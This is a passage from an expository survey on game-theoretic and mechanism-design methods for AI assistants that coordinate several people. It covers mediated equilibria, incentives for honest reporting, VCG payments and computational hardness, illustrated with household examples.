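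Planning backwards works again if, at every step, each player expects the same payoff whatever recommendation they receive. Always choosing the concert has this property. Anagnostides and colleagues find such equilibria by trying a grid of possible payoffs for each player and solving a linear program for each combination. For a game with *S* states, *H* steps and *A* actions per player, the method takes about *S*(*AH*/ε)^(*Cn*) time, where *n* is the number of players and *C* is a constant. This is polynomial for any fixed number of players, but the exponent grows with each extra player.

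They also prove PPAD-hardness for many players, even with only two steps, when the assistant draws its recommendations independently in each state. An assistant that stays involved can avoid this problem by tossing the coin only after Ana has met Ben, so its designer needs only the easier, step-by-step equilibrium.

### A mediator that hears and remembers

An assistant that stays in touch with people can also ask what they know, remember the answers and use them when advising others. It could, for example, ask Ana and Ben about their errands in confidence and tell each of them only whether to request the car. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that an algorithm can find the best equilibrium with such a mediator in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. "Best" can mean the highest expected value of welfare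 or of any other score attached to the outcomes.

A game tree lists every way the game could go, with a branch for each move by a player or by chance. Points that the player about to move cannot tell apart belong to the same information set. On Tuesday morning, for example, Ana cannot tell the branch where Ben has an errand from the one where he doesn't.

Zhang and Sandholm add the mediator to the game tree as another player. Before each move, the person whose turn it is reports their information set, and the mediator recommends an action, which the person is free to follow or not. By the revelation principle, Zhang and Sandholm can consider only equilibria in which everyone reports honestly and follows the recommendations. If some other arrangement of messages led to a good outcome, the mediator could simulate it by taking honest reports and working out what each person would have done.

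The enlarged tree could easily become exponentially bigger than the original, since it has to include lies. Two restrictions keep it small. An equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one person at a time, so the tree leaves out every case in which two people have deviated. In addition, a report that contradicts a person's earlier ones counts as silence. The tree's size is then at most roughly the number of points in the original tree times the number of information-set and action pairs.

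The mediator's probabilities are the unknowns of a linear program. Everyone's behaviour is fixed in advance as honest and obedient, so the expected welfare is linear in those probabilities. The constraints must also ensure that nobody can gain by any combination of lying, staying silent and disobeying. Each person has exponentially many such combinations, but the standard technique of linear-programming duality expresses this requirement with a polynomial number of constraints.

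Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard when the mediator cannot remember its conversations with all the players. Zhang and Sandholm show that several standard forms of correlated equilibrium correspond to a mediator that remembers only its conversation with the current player. When such a mediator advises Ben, it cannot use what it learned from Ana, yet its advice to one must fit its advice to the other. This is like a Dec-POMDP, where teammates must coordinate but cannot share what they observe. An assistant with an ordinary database has no reason to accept this limit, though a promise to keep each person's conversation separate would impose it.

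The program is smaller if people can withhold information but cannot lie, as when Ana can either show the assistant a hospital booking or say nothing. Its size is then almost proportional to that of the original tree. Zhang and Sandholm also cover cases where people can tell some lies but not others, provided that anyone who can pretend to be in a situation can also tell every lie available to someone who is really in it. This condition fails if Ana can pass off a 20-minute errand as 40 minutes and a 40-minute errand as an hour, but cannot pass off a 20-minute errand as an hour. The program then still finds the best equilibrium with honest reports, but a more complicated exchange of messages might do better.

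Zhang and Sandholm tested the method on two-player games based on battleship, a smuggler and a sheriff, and ridesharing. In the ridesharing games, where chance events were not public, mediators to whom nobody could lie were much faster to compute than optimal correlated equilibria. In the largest of these games, which had 229,888 possible endings, the programs for such mediators took seconds, while those for correlated equilibria and for mediators to whom people could lie ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes. Mediators to whom people could lie were often harder to compute in practice than optimal correlated equilibria, even though only the latter problem is NP-hard, because a program solvable in polynomial time can still be very large.

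When players could lie to the mediator in the plotted battleship and sheriff games, only one pair of payoffs was possible, and it gave each player the worst payoff of any ordinary correlated equilibrium. In the ridesharing games, the mediator improved payoffs by passing information between players.

### Committing to a policy

The mediator's linear program also computes an optimal commitment, in which the assistant announces a policy and everyone else responds to it. In a matrix game, finding an optimal commitment against a player with several possible types is NP-hard if the leader must use one strategy against all of them, because the leader has to work out which reply each type will choose. This difficulty disappears when the player reports its type, because the assistant can prepare a different response for each report and only needs to make honesty worthwhile, which is a linear condition.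 Zhang and Sandholm recover an earlier polynomial-time algorithm for designing randomised mechanisms as a special case.

Commitment can achieve more than correlation when the assistant controls some of the actions. Suppose Ana lets the assistant choose for her in the living-room game, and it announces that it will yield with probability 2/3. Ben expects 4.67 whether he yields or insists. If he yields, Ana gets 6.33 and the total is 11. A probability slightly below 2/3 would make yielding strictly better for Ben and lower the total only slightly. The assistant could toss a coin each evening to decide which housemate to act for, so that each would expect 5.5.

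| Arrangement in the living-room game | Total for the pair |
|---|---|
| One housemate always insists | 9 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 9.33 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 10.5 |
| Assistant commits on behalf of one housemate | 11 |
| Both always yield, each passing up a gain of 1 | 12 |

The assistant has to keep its commitment even when that lowers welfare. Once Ben has yielded, total welfare is 12 if the assistant also yields and 9 if it insists, so an assistant that maximised welfare each evening would always yield. Ben would soon notice and start to insist, and the total would fall to 9. A designer who wants to benefit from commitment must therefore prevent the assistant from reconsidering.

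### When the description is too large

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of a game tree can still take very long if the tree is large. If Ana and Ben start the week with empty lists, the car calendar has 622,740 possible endings, nearly three times as many as the largest ridesharing game. Over ten working days, it has about 214 billion. Posting both lists reduced the week to 49 small games, but a game tree has a separate branch for every history. The mediator result is therefore most useful for short interactions, such as deciding on one dinner or who gets the car for one evening, unless the designer can find a shorter description of the game.

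If 40 colleagues each choose a morning or an afternoon, the full payoff table has about a trillion rows, but a one-line rule about crowding may generate it. In 2008, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed how to find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time in many games with such short descriptions. But Barman and Ligett proved in 2015 that, in some of these games, finding any coarse correlated equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one is NP-hard. An assistant for a large group may therefore be able to compute an equilibrium but unable to say anything useful about how good it is.

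In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) extend the hardness of correlated equilibrium from polytope games to two-player games with simple quadratic payoffs. In their construction, each strategy is a list of numbers. The first player tries to match the second player's list, and the second tries to match the result of applying a function *f* to the first player's list. At a Nash equilibrium, both choose a list that *f* leaves unchanged, and such lists are hard to find. A correlated equilibrium that randomizes over polynomially many pairs of lists is just as hard to find, if the accuracy is fine enough relative to the number of pairs. This proof does not need PCP-for-PPAD. The complexity of finding an accurate correlated equilibrium in game trees is still open when players see their whole recommended strategy in advance.

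A designer can avoid this hardness by considering fewer deviations. In a linear correlated equilibrium, nobody can gain by applying a linear rule to their recommended strategy, and these equilibria take polynomial time to compute even in the games just described. The restriction seems reasonable for housemates, who are unlikely to find complicated ways to exploit their recommendations, but it is less safe if they have software agents searching on their behalf.

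### When nobody computes the equilibrium centrally

Some designers may hope that people, or their separate assistants, will reach an equilibrium by adapting to one another. The usual method is no-regret learning, in which each player gradually shifts towards actions that would have worked well so far. As Garrido-Merchán points out, players who learn this way reach coarse correlated equilibria, although people often say that the method leads to correlated equilibria.

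*The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2024) shows that the speed of such learning depends on whether the game has several stages. In a Bayesian game, which has one stage, each player learns their type and then everyone acts once. The paper's learning method reaches an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that does not depend on the number of types. Each player learns separately for each of their types, which works because nobody's behaviour affects how often a type comes up. A single dinner where each person's tastes are private fits this model.

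The number of rounds still depends heavily on the accuracy required. For *n* actions and an error of ε, it is about (log *n*/ε²)^(1/ε), ignoring constants. With ten actions, this formula gives about 85 rounds for an error of 0.5 and about 4 × 10²³ for an error of 0.1.

Learning in general game trees is much slower. Peng and Rubinstein proved that learning even a coarse correlated equilibrium can take far more rounds than any fixed power of log *m*, where *m* is the number of information sets. The result holds for three players, a fixed error, and learners that use polynomial time, assuming that PPAD problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms. The proof repeats a hard game many times within one tree. Players who learn separately for a few rounds produce a mixture of only a few joint strategies. Over the repetitions, each player can work out from the others' moves which joint strategy they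 are following. Once the shared randomness is no longer hidden, their play is close to a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved a lower bound for full correlated equilibria without relying on unproved assumptions. The bound concerns swap regret, the most a learner could have gained by consistently replacing each strategy it used with another. In game trees, a learner can need exponentially many rounds to bring its average swap regret below an inverse polynomial, even with unlimited computing power.

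Designers may want a learning assistant to have low swap regret because it protects against manipulation. In matrix games, a strategic opponent facing a learner with low swap regret can eventually gain no more than it could by publicly committing to a strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work by Arunachaleswaran and others on a weaker measure, profile swap regret, which gives the same protection in polytope games and has efficient algorithms. A learning assistant can therefore have this protection without meeting the stronger condition, which takes exponential computation.

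### Trust in the mediator

These lower bounds on learning don't prevent an assistant from computing an equilibrium itself and recommending it. But people still have to follow the recommendations, and the mathematically best solution gives them little reason to. In the living-room game, Ana expects the same payoff whether she obeys "yield" or ignores it, so a slight suspicion that Ben gets "yield" more often than the assistant admits would make her insist.

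The designer can choose probabilities that make obeying strictly better than disobeying. If the assistant tells both housemates to yield 40% of the time and otherwise tells one to yield and the other to insist, choosing each equally often, Ana gains about 0.29 by obeying "yield", and each housemate's expected payoff falls only from 5.25 to 5.1. Ana also has to believe that Ben will obey. If he ignores "yield" more than a third of the time, she does better to yield when the assistant tells her to insist.

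Economists have tested this with people playing games of the same kind. Duffy and Feltovich reported in 2010 that participants typically followed private recommendations only when they came from a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the available Nash equilibria. In a 2007 experiment by Cason and Sharma, participants were reluctant to follow some recommendations when playing against other people, but followed them when playing against robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings. Their reluctance therefore seems to have come from doubt about what the other players would do.

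## Proofs about rules that make honest reporting worthwhile

If Ana has a strategy that is best for her whatever Ben does, she doesn't need to consider what he will do. In the earlier of their two papers, Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism straightforward if it gives every person such a strategy. With a straightforward mechanism, neither the housemates nor the designer has to compute an equilibrium.

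The revelation principle also holds for straightforward mechanisms, as Nisan and Ronen note in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011). A designer therefore needs to consider only mechanisms that ask people for their preferences and make it best for them to answer honestly. Any limit on these mechanisms also applies to straightforward mechanisms in general.

If people report honestly, the assistant is left with a planning problem. Suppose Ana and Ben have honestly reported their types, and the assistant alone chooses the actions in a world whose state it can observe. Maximising the sum of their two known rewards is then an ordinary MDP, which can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. The assistant has no equilibrium to find, so PPAD-hardness does not arise, and nobody keeps receiving private information, so neither does NEXP-hardness. The difficulty is that good straightforward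 mechanisms may not exist, or may require too great a sacrifice.

### What Gibbard's theorem allows

The rule that orders pizza whenever the housemates name different favourites is straightforward only for some tastes. Honesty is best for both housemates under their first pair of rewards for curry, pizza and sushi, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). But if Ana's rewards are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and Ben names sushi, she gets 0.1 from pizza by honestly naming curry and 0.3 from sushi by naming it too.

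Gibbard proved in 1973 that every deterministic rule has this weakness if people may have any preferences, unless one person dictates the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. In 1978 he extended the theorem to rules that use chance. Apart from a technical condition, a straightforward mechanism must be a lottery over rules that each either allow only two outcomes or let a single person choose from a fixed menu.

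In their later paper, Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem to an assistant that learns by watching. Each person does a task once, and the assistant then does it in a way meant to maximise total welfare. The theorem applies even though nobody states a preference, because finitely many states, actions and steps allow only finitely many demonstrations, and each demonstration can be treated as a ballot.

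Lotteries can still do fairly well. If the assistant tosses a coin to decide which housemate picks the dinner, honesty is best, and the expected total is 0.6 with the first pair of rewards. The assistant does better if it draws two of the three dishes at random, asks each housemate which of the two they prefer, and tosses a coin if they disagree. Honesty is still best, and the expected total rises to 0.67, a sixth less than the 0.8 from the best dish. With the second pair of rewards, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the total is 0.9, which is the best possible.

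The theorem also does not apply if preferences are restricted. For example, three housemates setting a thermostat may each have an ideal temperature and like other temperatures less the further they are from it. If an assistant then chooses the middle of the three reported ideals, nobody has a reason to lie. Another restriction is that people value money in the same way and can pay one another. Fickinger and colleagues use neither restriction, because rewards for real tasks often have several separate peaks and the researchers do not want the assistant to charge its users.

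### Computing a profitable lie

Fickinger and colleagues show that lying is not too hard to compute when an assistant learns by feature matching, a widely used family of methods. Some theorists have hoped it would be, as it is in the worst case for certain voting rules. In feature matching, the assistant describes behaviour by counts of certain features, pools everyone's demonstrations, and infers a reward function under which its own expected counts equal the average counts in the demonstrations.

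Suppose the only feature is how many of the next ten evenings are quiet. Ana wants six, and Ben demonstrates two. If Ana honestly demonstrates six, the assistant aims for four. If she demonstrates ten, it aims for six, which is exactly what she wants. In general, with *N* people, a strategic demonstrator wants their own counts to be as close as possible to

*N*φ\* − (the sum of everyone else's counts)

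where φ\* stands for the counts they would like the assistant to produce. The target may be out of reach, since nobody can demonstrate 14 quiet evenings out of ten. Finding the closest achievable counts is a least-squares problem. Its unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step, and its constraints are linear, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

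The later paper calls the result a best response. The earlier one more cautiously calls it approximate, because closeness in feature counts is only a proxy for the reward the person receives. Using the method also requires knowing what the others have demonstrated. Neither limitation offers much protection against lying, since a person can benefit from an imperfect lie.

The earlier paper tests the method on a five-by-six grid with three features and 40 steps. The second person's reward weights the features 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cares only about the first feature, the second does best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cares only about the third, the method finds a misleading demonstration that serves the second person better. In the later paper's gridworld, computing such a demonstration took very little time.

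### Demonstrations with consequences

People have a reason to be honest if their demonstrations affect their own lives. Fickinger and colleagues call a game collegial if people earn a sufficient share of their reward through their own actions. Person *i* chooses a demonstration τ*ᵢ* to maximise

β*Rᵢ*(τ*ᵢ*) + the expected value of *Rᵢ*(what the assistant does)

where β measures how much the demonstration matters to them compared with the assistant's later behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and *M*, their theorem is that every mechanism is straightforward when β > *M*. A demonstration worse than the person's best one costs at least β, and influencing the assistant can gain at most *M*.

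This argument is sound for a single step, but *M* in the paper limits the reward per step. Over *T* steps the assistant's behaviour can be worth up to *TM*, so the condition should be β > *TM*. For example, suppose there are two steps, with *M* = 1 and β = 1.5. Ana's best demonstration earns her 2 but leads to assistant behaviour worth 0, while another earns her 1 but leads to behaviour worth 2. Honesty gives her 1.5 × 2 + 0 = 3, and the misleading demonstration gives her 1.5 × 1 + 2 = 3.5. Even when β > *TM*, someone with two equally good demonstrations may choose between them strategically.

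For rewards that are not whole numbers, the condition becomes β > *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. Suppose Ana and Ben each order their own lunch, and the assistant uses those orders to choose one shared dinner. With the first pair of rewards, *M* is 0.6 and γ is 0.2, so lunch must matter more than three times as much as dinner. This means more than three-quarters of what is at stake must depend on the housemates' own choices. If the rewards for Ana's two favourite dishes differed by only 0.01, lunch would have to matter more than 60 times as much. A designer who does not know people's tastes does not know γ, and no finite β is enough for all tastes.

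The earlier paper gets similar results by having people demonstrate repeatedly. Suppose the assistant counts the dish Ana orders most often as her vote. Seven lunches are enough to keep her honest. To change her vote, she would have to order something other than curry at least four times. She would lose at least 0.8 by doing so, and no dinner is worth more than 0.6 to her. This works if the assistant watches for a week and then orders one dinner, but not if it then orders dinner for a year.

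In the later paper's gridworld, one person was always honest while β varied for the other. Honesty became best for the second person when β exceeded 100, and total welfare rose significantly. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to train Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist remarks. Anonymous pranksters lost nothing by writing offensive messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences.

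A smaller β can still reduce manipulation. Suppose three people vote on three options, each voter's rewards sum to 1, the option with the most votes wins, and chance breaks ties. The later paper finds that a third of all possible sets of rewards would sometimes lead a voter to lie when β = 0, compared with a ninth when β = 1. For example, suppose a third housemate, Carla, has rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 to her, so with β = 0 she gains about 0.07 by switching to her second choice. With β = 1, she also loses 0.1 directly by switching, so she stays honest. With rewards of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, she would still lie, because she would gain about 0.09 and lose only 0.03.

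The earlier paper gives a ninth as the share that demonstration removes, not the share that remains, but working through the geometry supports the later paper. Either way, this is a share of all possible tastes, so it is weak evidence of how often real people would lie.

### Learning more than favourites

Even if the housemates choose their lunches honestly, the assistant learns only their favourites, which is not enough to pick the best dinner. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a mechanism that gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking. In each round, every person picks an action, and the assistant carries it out only if that person has not picked it before. Since people prefer rewards sooner, they pick their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on.

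An action scores 1 point when someone picks it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. At the end, the assistant chooses an action with probability proportional to its total score. After each round, the assistant also has a small chance of stopping and choosing completely at random. These chances add up to one half over the whole process.

The scoring part amounts to picking a person at random and then picking one of their choices, with higher-ranked choices more likely. So it is a lottery over rules that each depend on one person, as Gibbard's theorem requires. With the first pair of housemates' rewards, the final dinner has an expected total reward of 0.66, compared with 0.8 for the best dish. With the second pair, it is 0.72, compared with 0.9. The vote between two random dishes does slightly better in the first case and much better in the second.

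The ranking mechanism has the advantage that its guarantee holds for any number of people. The best possible welfare is at most √(*M* log *M*) times the expected welfare of the final action, up to a constant factor, where *M* is now the number of actions. Even if that constant is 1, this bound is about 21 for 100 actions, so an assistant could meet the guarantee while delivering only about a twentieth of the welfare it might have achieved.

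### Paying for honesty

Charging people money makes much better mechanisms possible. Vickrey, Clarke and Groves developed the standard method, called VCG, in which the assistant picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss they impose on the others. Suppose the housemates' three options are worth 6, 4 and 0 euros to Ana, and 0, 4 and 6 euros to Ben. The assistant orders pizza, the second option, for a total of 8. Without Ana, Ben would have had sushi, the third option, which is worth 6 euros to him instead of 4, so Ana pays 2 euros. Ben pays 2 euros for the same reason.

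If Ana claims that curry is worth 10 to her, the assistant orders curry. She gets a dinner worth 6 but has to pay 6, since Ben now gets nothing. She would have gained 2 by reporting honestly. More generally, a VCG payment makes each person's payoff equal to total welfare plus an amount that their report cannot change. The assistant maximises that total, so nobody can gain by misleading it, whatever the others report.

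With the second pair of rewards, VCG picks curry or sushi. It therefore finds the best dish in both cases, which no rule based on favourites can do. But in the first case, 4 euros leave the household, and giving the money back in a way that depended on each person's own report would restore the incentive to lie.

Extending this to a longer interaction requires charging people for how they affect others' futures. In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) do this at every step. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each need a shared car for one evening, for errands worth 10, 8 and 5 euros, and each evening of delay reduces an errand's value by 10%. Ana goes first and makes the other two wait an extra evening, which costs Ben 0.80 and Carla 0.45, so she pays 1.25 euros. In a one-off auction for a single evening, she would have paid 8. Ben then pays 0.50 for delaying Carla, who pays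 nothing.

People may also report private news each day as they receive it. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2012), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, give the example of taxi drivers who could lie about where they are to get more fares. Their simplest mechanism pays each driver the combined earnings of all the others. Every driver then wants to maximise total earnings, but the planner must pay out those total earnings multiplied by one less than the number of drivers. A second version subtracts a fixed charge, based on what the others are expected to earn from the known starting point, so that the expected payments are zero.

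Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, design a mechanism that also keeps all the money within the group. It can work without outside enforcement if people are patient enough and their situations keep changing in a suitably regular way. The table compares the three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Where the money goes | Whether people want to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Cavallo and colleagues, with the fixed charge | Payments cancel out on average | Yes at the start, but they may later want to leave |
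| Bergemann and Välimäki | The planner keeps a surplus | Yes, at every step |
| Athey and Segal | It stays within the group | Yes, if people are patient and their situations change regularly |

The guarantee that honesty pays is weaker in these mechanisms than in the one-off version. Honesty is sure to be Ana's best choice only if the others are honest too. The assistant plans ahead by assuming that Ben's reports will follow a known pattern. If he lies, the plan is wrong, and Ana may gain by correcting it with a lie of her own. The designer knows the honest equilibrium in advance, so nobody has to search for it, but people have to trust one another to follow it.

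The mechanisms also assume that a euro is worth the same to everyone. If Ana earns five times as much as Ben, she may outbid him for an evening that he needs more than she does. Fickinger and colleagues point out that willingness to pay is a poor measure of preference when wealth is unequal. Bergemann and Välimäki also assume that everyone discounts the future equally and agrees on the probabilities of future events, and that people's private information is independent. Two housemates who work for the same firm and hear about the same deadlines would violate the independence assumption.

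Another assumption is that Ana's information does not affect what an outcome is worth to Ben. This assumption fails if she knows the sushi restaurant has just changed its chef. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed in 2001 that when people have several pieces of independent information of this kind, no mechanism can generally achieve the highest welfare.

Payments do not make the planning easy. Bergemann and Välimäki's planner has to solve the problem once with everyone included and once more with each person left out in turn. Cavallo and colleagues note that the number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of people. Ten people with four possible situations each have 1,048,576 joint situations. If only one person can act at a time and everyone else's situation stays unchanged while they wait, the planner can instead give each person a score, called a Gittins index, that depends only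 on that person's situation, and always choose the person with the highest score. For these ten people, it then needs to solve only 40 small problems. Ana and Ben's car calendar does not meet the second condition, because new errands appear while they wait.

### People who disagree about the facts

In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell drop the assumption that people agree on probabilities, but assume that the assistant already knows their preferences and beliefs. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot be made better for one person without making them worse for another. If people share beliefs, a theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their rewards, with fixed weights. If their beliefs differ, the weights have to change over time.

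In their example, recast here with Ana and Ben, a robot is about to divide a cake. Each person values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Ana is 90% sure it is red and Ben is 90% sure it is green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ana when it is red and to Ben when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed-weight sum of their values, at least one of them expects 20 or less.

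The optimal policy starts with a weight for each person and multiplies it by the probability that person's beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana thought a red cake was nine times as likely as Ben did. If the cake is red, her weight becomes nine times his and she gets all of it, as if she had won a bet.

Finding such a policy is an ordinary single-agent planning problem. The planner solves a POMDP in which a weighted coin toss decides whether the world and the rewards are as Ana sees them or as Ben does. This can still be PSPACE-hard, but it doesn't require finding an equilibrium.

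If the assistant has to ask people for their beliefs, the policy gives them a reason to lie. Suppose Ben claims to think that red and green are equally likely. With equal starting weights, the robot now splits a red cake and gives him all of a green one. By his real beliefs, he expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 instead of 27. Ana expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than she would get if the robot always split the cake. Critch and Russell rule this out with an assumption they call critical, that everyone already knows everyone else's beliefs and preferences. They also leave for later work the case where the principals can still influence the system once it is running. That case matters because Ben would want to change the deal as soon as he saw a red cake.

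### Approximate planning can bring lying back

VCG payments prevent lying only if the assistant finds the outcome with the highest reported welfare. Finding that outcome is NP-hard when people want combinations of things, as when Ana wants the car on Saturday only if she also gets the tent. With 100 items to divide, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even much more than a tenth of the best welfare unless P equals NP.

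Replacing an exact algorithm with an approximate one, while keeping the same payment rule, can remove the incentive to be honest. Nisan and Ronen illustrate this with an auction in which Alice, Bob and Carol value an item at $2 million, $1.7 million and $1 million. A faulty algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the price of the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would rather bid slightly less than Bob so that she wins, and then Bob would want to bid less than her. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

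Under VCG payments, each person's payoff still rises and falls with total welfare, as measured by their own true value and the others' reports. Alice therefore lies only to help the algorithm find a better outcome. But if several people lie for this reason at once, the result can be worse than if all had been honest.

Nisan and Ronen prove that this problem affects almost every reasonable approximation. In auctions where people bid on combinations of items, a VCG-based mechanism can be truthful only if, apart from rare cases involving ties, its algorithm finds the best outcome within some fixed set. If that set leaves out any possible outcome, the mechanism will sometimes fail to give an item to the only person who wants it. For a broad class of cost-minimisation problems, such as choosing the cheapest route through a network whose links have different owners, a truthful VCG-based mechanism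 must either be exactly optimal or sometimes be arbitrarily far from optimal. Giving fixed weights to different people does not help, and Nisan and Ronen leave open whether randomised algorithms do.

In a small household, the assistant can avoid the problem by checking every option. Two people can share a car over five evenings in only 32 ways. For larger problems, the designer can limit the options, for example by having the assistant choose whichever of 20 prepared rotas has the highest reported welfare. Honest reporting is still best because the assistant optimises perfectly over those 20, but the chosen rota may leave Ana without the car on a Wednesday when nobody else needs it. An extreme version gives everything to the person who values the whole bundle most. With *n* people, this achieves at least 1/*n* of the best possible welfare.

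Nisan and Ronen's other repair lets each person submit an appeal along with an honest report. An appeal is a short program that proposes different inputs for the algorithm. The assistant runs the algorithm on the honest reports and on every proposed alternative, then picks the outcome with the highest welfare according to the honest reports. If Ana suspects that the algorithm would do better if she hid her interest in having the car without the tent, she can use an appeal to test this instead of lying. When people are honest, the result is never worse than the algorithm's own answer, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of people.

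The argument for honesty is weaker here than for exact VCG. Ana has no reason to lie if her appeal can test every helpful lie she knows of within the time limit. A person who could predict other people's appeals might still gain by lying, and Nisan and Ronen did not find natural limits on people's computing power under which honesty is an equilibrium.

### Searching for a mechanism by computer

A designer with an unusual problem can have a computer search for the best mechanism, but even with only one person, this can be harder than planning for the same problem without strategic behaviour. In *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Zhang and Conitzer (2021) study a designer who controls all the actions and a person who alone sees the state and reports it at each step. If the person were always honest, the designer would face a Markov decision process, which is easy to solve. If the person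 may lie, guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the best achievable value is NP-hard when the number of steps can be large.

The designer in these proofs maximises an arbitrary objective, which need not be welfare. But without payments, any such objective can represent the total reward of two people, Ana, who makes the reports, and Ben, whose preferences are already known. The model therefore includes simple assistants that serve two people.

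The problem is harder because remembering the past is useful. Without money, the assistant can reward Ana for admitting that she doesn't need the car today by giving her priority tomorrow. The best rule may then depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas the best policy for an MDP needs only the current state and the time. Zhang and Conitzer prove that rules that ignore the past can be arbitrarily worse than the best ones, and that the best rule of this simpler kind is just as hard to approximate.

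For a fixed number of steps, they give a linear program that finds the best mechanism in polynomial time, with or without payments. The program's size depends on the number of possible histories. With four states and three actions, there are 248,832 histories over five steps and about 2 × 10³² over 30 steps. This is consistent with Zhang and Sandholm's polynomial-time algorithm for mediators, which takes a game tree as input. The tree already lists every history, so it is exponentially longer than the description of an MDP.

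Zhang and Conitzer also give an algorithm for long interactions with people who care only about their immediate reward. In this case, the best mechanism needs to store only the previous state and action, and the algorithm's running time grows linearly with the number of steps. This could suit an assistant that books rooms for a stream of one-time visitors, but not one for housemates who expect to share a car for years. In tests on artificial problems, mechanisms that took incentives into account still performed well as the person's interests moved away from the designer's, while those that ignored incentives got worse much faster.

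Another approach is to search only among mechanisms known to be truthful. An affine maximiser works like VCG but gives each person a fixed weight and each outcome a fixed bonus. Honesty remains each person's best strategy for any positive weights and any bonuses, provided the assistant finds the exact maximum. The designer can therefore tune these numbers on sample data without creating new reasons to lie. Researchers have had good results with this method in one-off auctions, and *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) extends it to decisions over time. Neural networks can represent a wider range of mechanisms, but training them with a penalty for profitable lies makes honesty only approximately the best strategy.

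## How hard random, perturbed and benchmark instances are

Worst-case theorems do not establish how common hard games are. Theorists have partly answered this question for matrix games by drawing payoffs at random. For team problems, most of the evidence comes from running solvers on standard test problems.

### Random payoffs

Suppose Ana and Ben have *n* actions each, and every payoff in their table is an independent random number. A cell of the table is an equilibrium if Ana's payoff is the highest in its column and Ben's is the highest in its row. Each condition holds with probability 1/*n*, so a given cell is an equilibrium with probability 1/*n*². Since there are *n*² cells, the table has one such equilibrium on average, however large the game is. The chance that it has at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as *n* grows. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) call this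 a folklore result in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*. An algorithm can find such a cell by checking every cell, and a game with 1,000 actions each has only a million cells.

Most of the other random games are easy too. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed in the 2000s that a random game usually has an equilibrium in which each player mixes only two actions, and that searching for one takes roughly *n*³ steps. The chance that no such equilibrium exists shrinks at least as fast as 1/log *n*, but nobody has proved that it shrinks much faster. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this rate is too slow to guarantee a good average running time. When the search fails, the algorithm must use a general method, and the best known guarantee for the standard one, Lemke–Howson, is about 2.6ⁿ steps. With 100 actions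 that is about 3 × 10⁴¹ steps, so a few failures could dominate the average. This matters less to an assistant, which can stop after a minute and do something simpler.

Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game in which every payoff is 0 or 1 is PPAD-complete in the worst case. Collevecchio and colleagues found an algorithm that takes polynomial time on average when each payoff is 1 with probability *p*. Their result holds for nearly every way in which *p* can depend on *n*, the number of actions each player has. When 1s are common, some cell almost certainly gives both players a 1, and that cell is an equilibrium because neither player can do better. With ten actions each and *p* = 1/2, the chance that no such cell exists is about 3 in 10 trillion. When 1s are rarer, the algorithm looks for short cycles of winning replies. Two narrow ranges of *p*, near 1/*n* and 1/√*n*, remain open.

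These results depend on independent payoffs, which people who share a home do not have. If Ana's gain is always Ben's loss, a random game with ten actions each has an equilibrium in a single cell only about once in 9,000 games, because a cell that is unusually good for one of them is unusually bad for the other. Linear programming can still solve these games. Games in which everyone's rewards coincide are even easier, since the best cell is always an equilibrium. A household's game lies somewhere between the two, and the theorems on random games do not establish how hard such games are.

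### Hard games with random noise

Smoothed analysis starts from a game that an adversary has chosen and adds a random error to every payoff. If the errors usually make the game easy to solve, the hard cases depend on exact payoffs. This test is sensible for designers because their estimates of people's payoffs always contain errors. An encouraging precedent is the simplex algorithm for linear programs, which takes exponential time on certain contrived inputs but works well in practice. Spielman and Teng proved in 2004 that random noise brings its average running time down to a polynomial.

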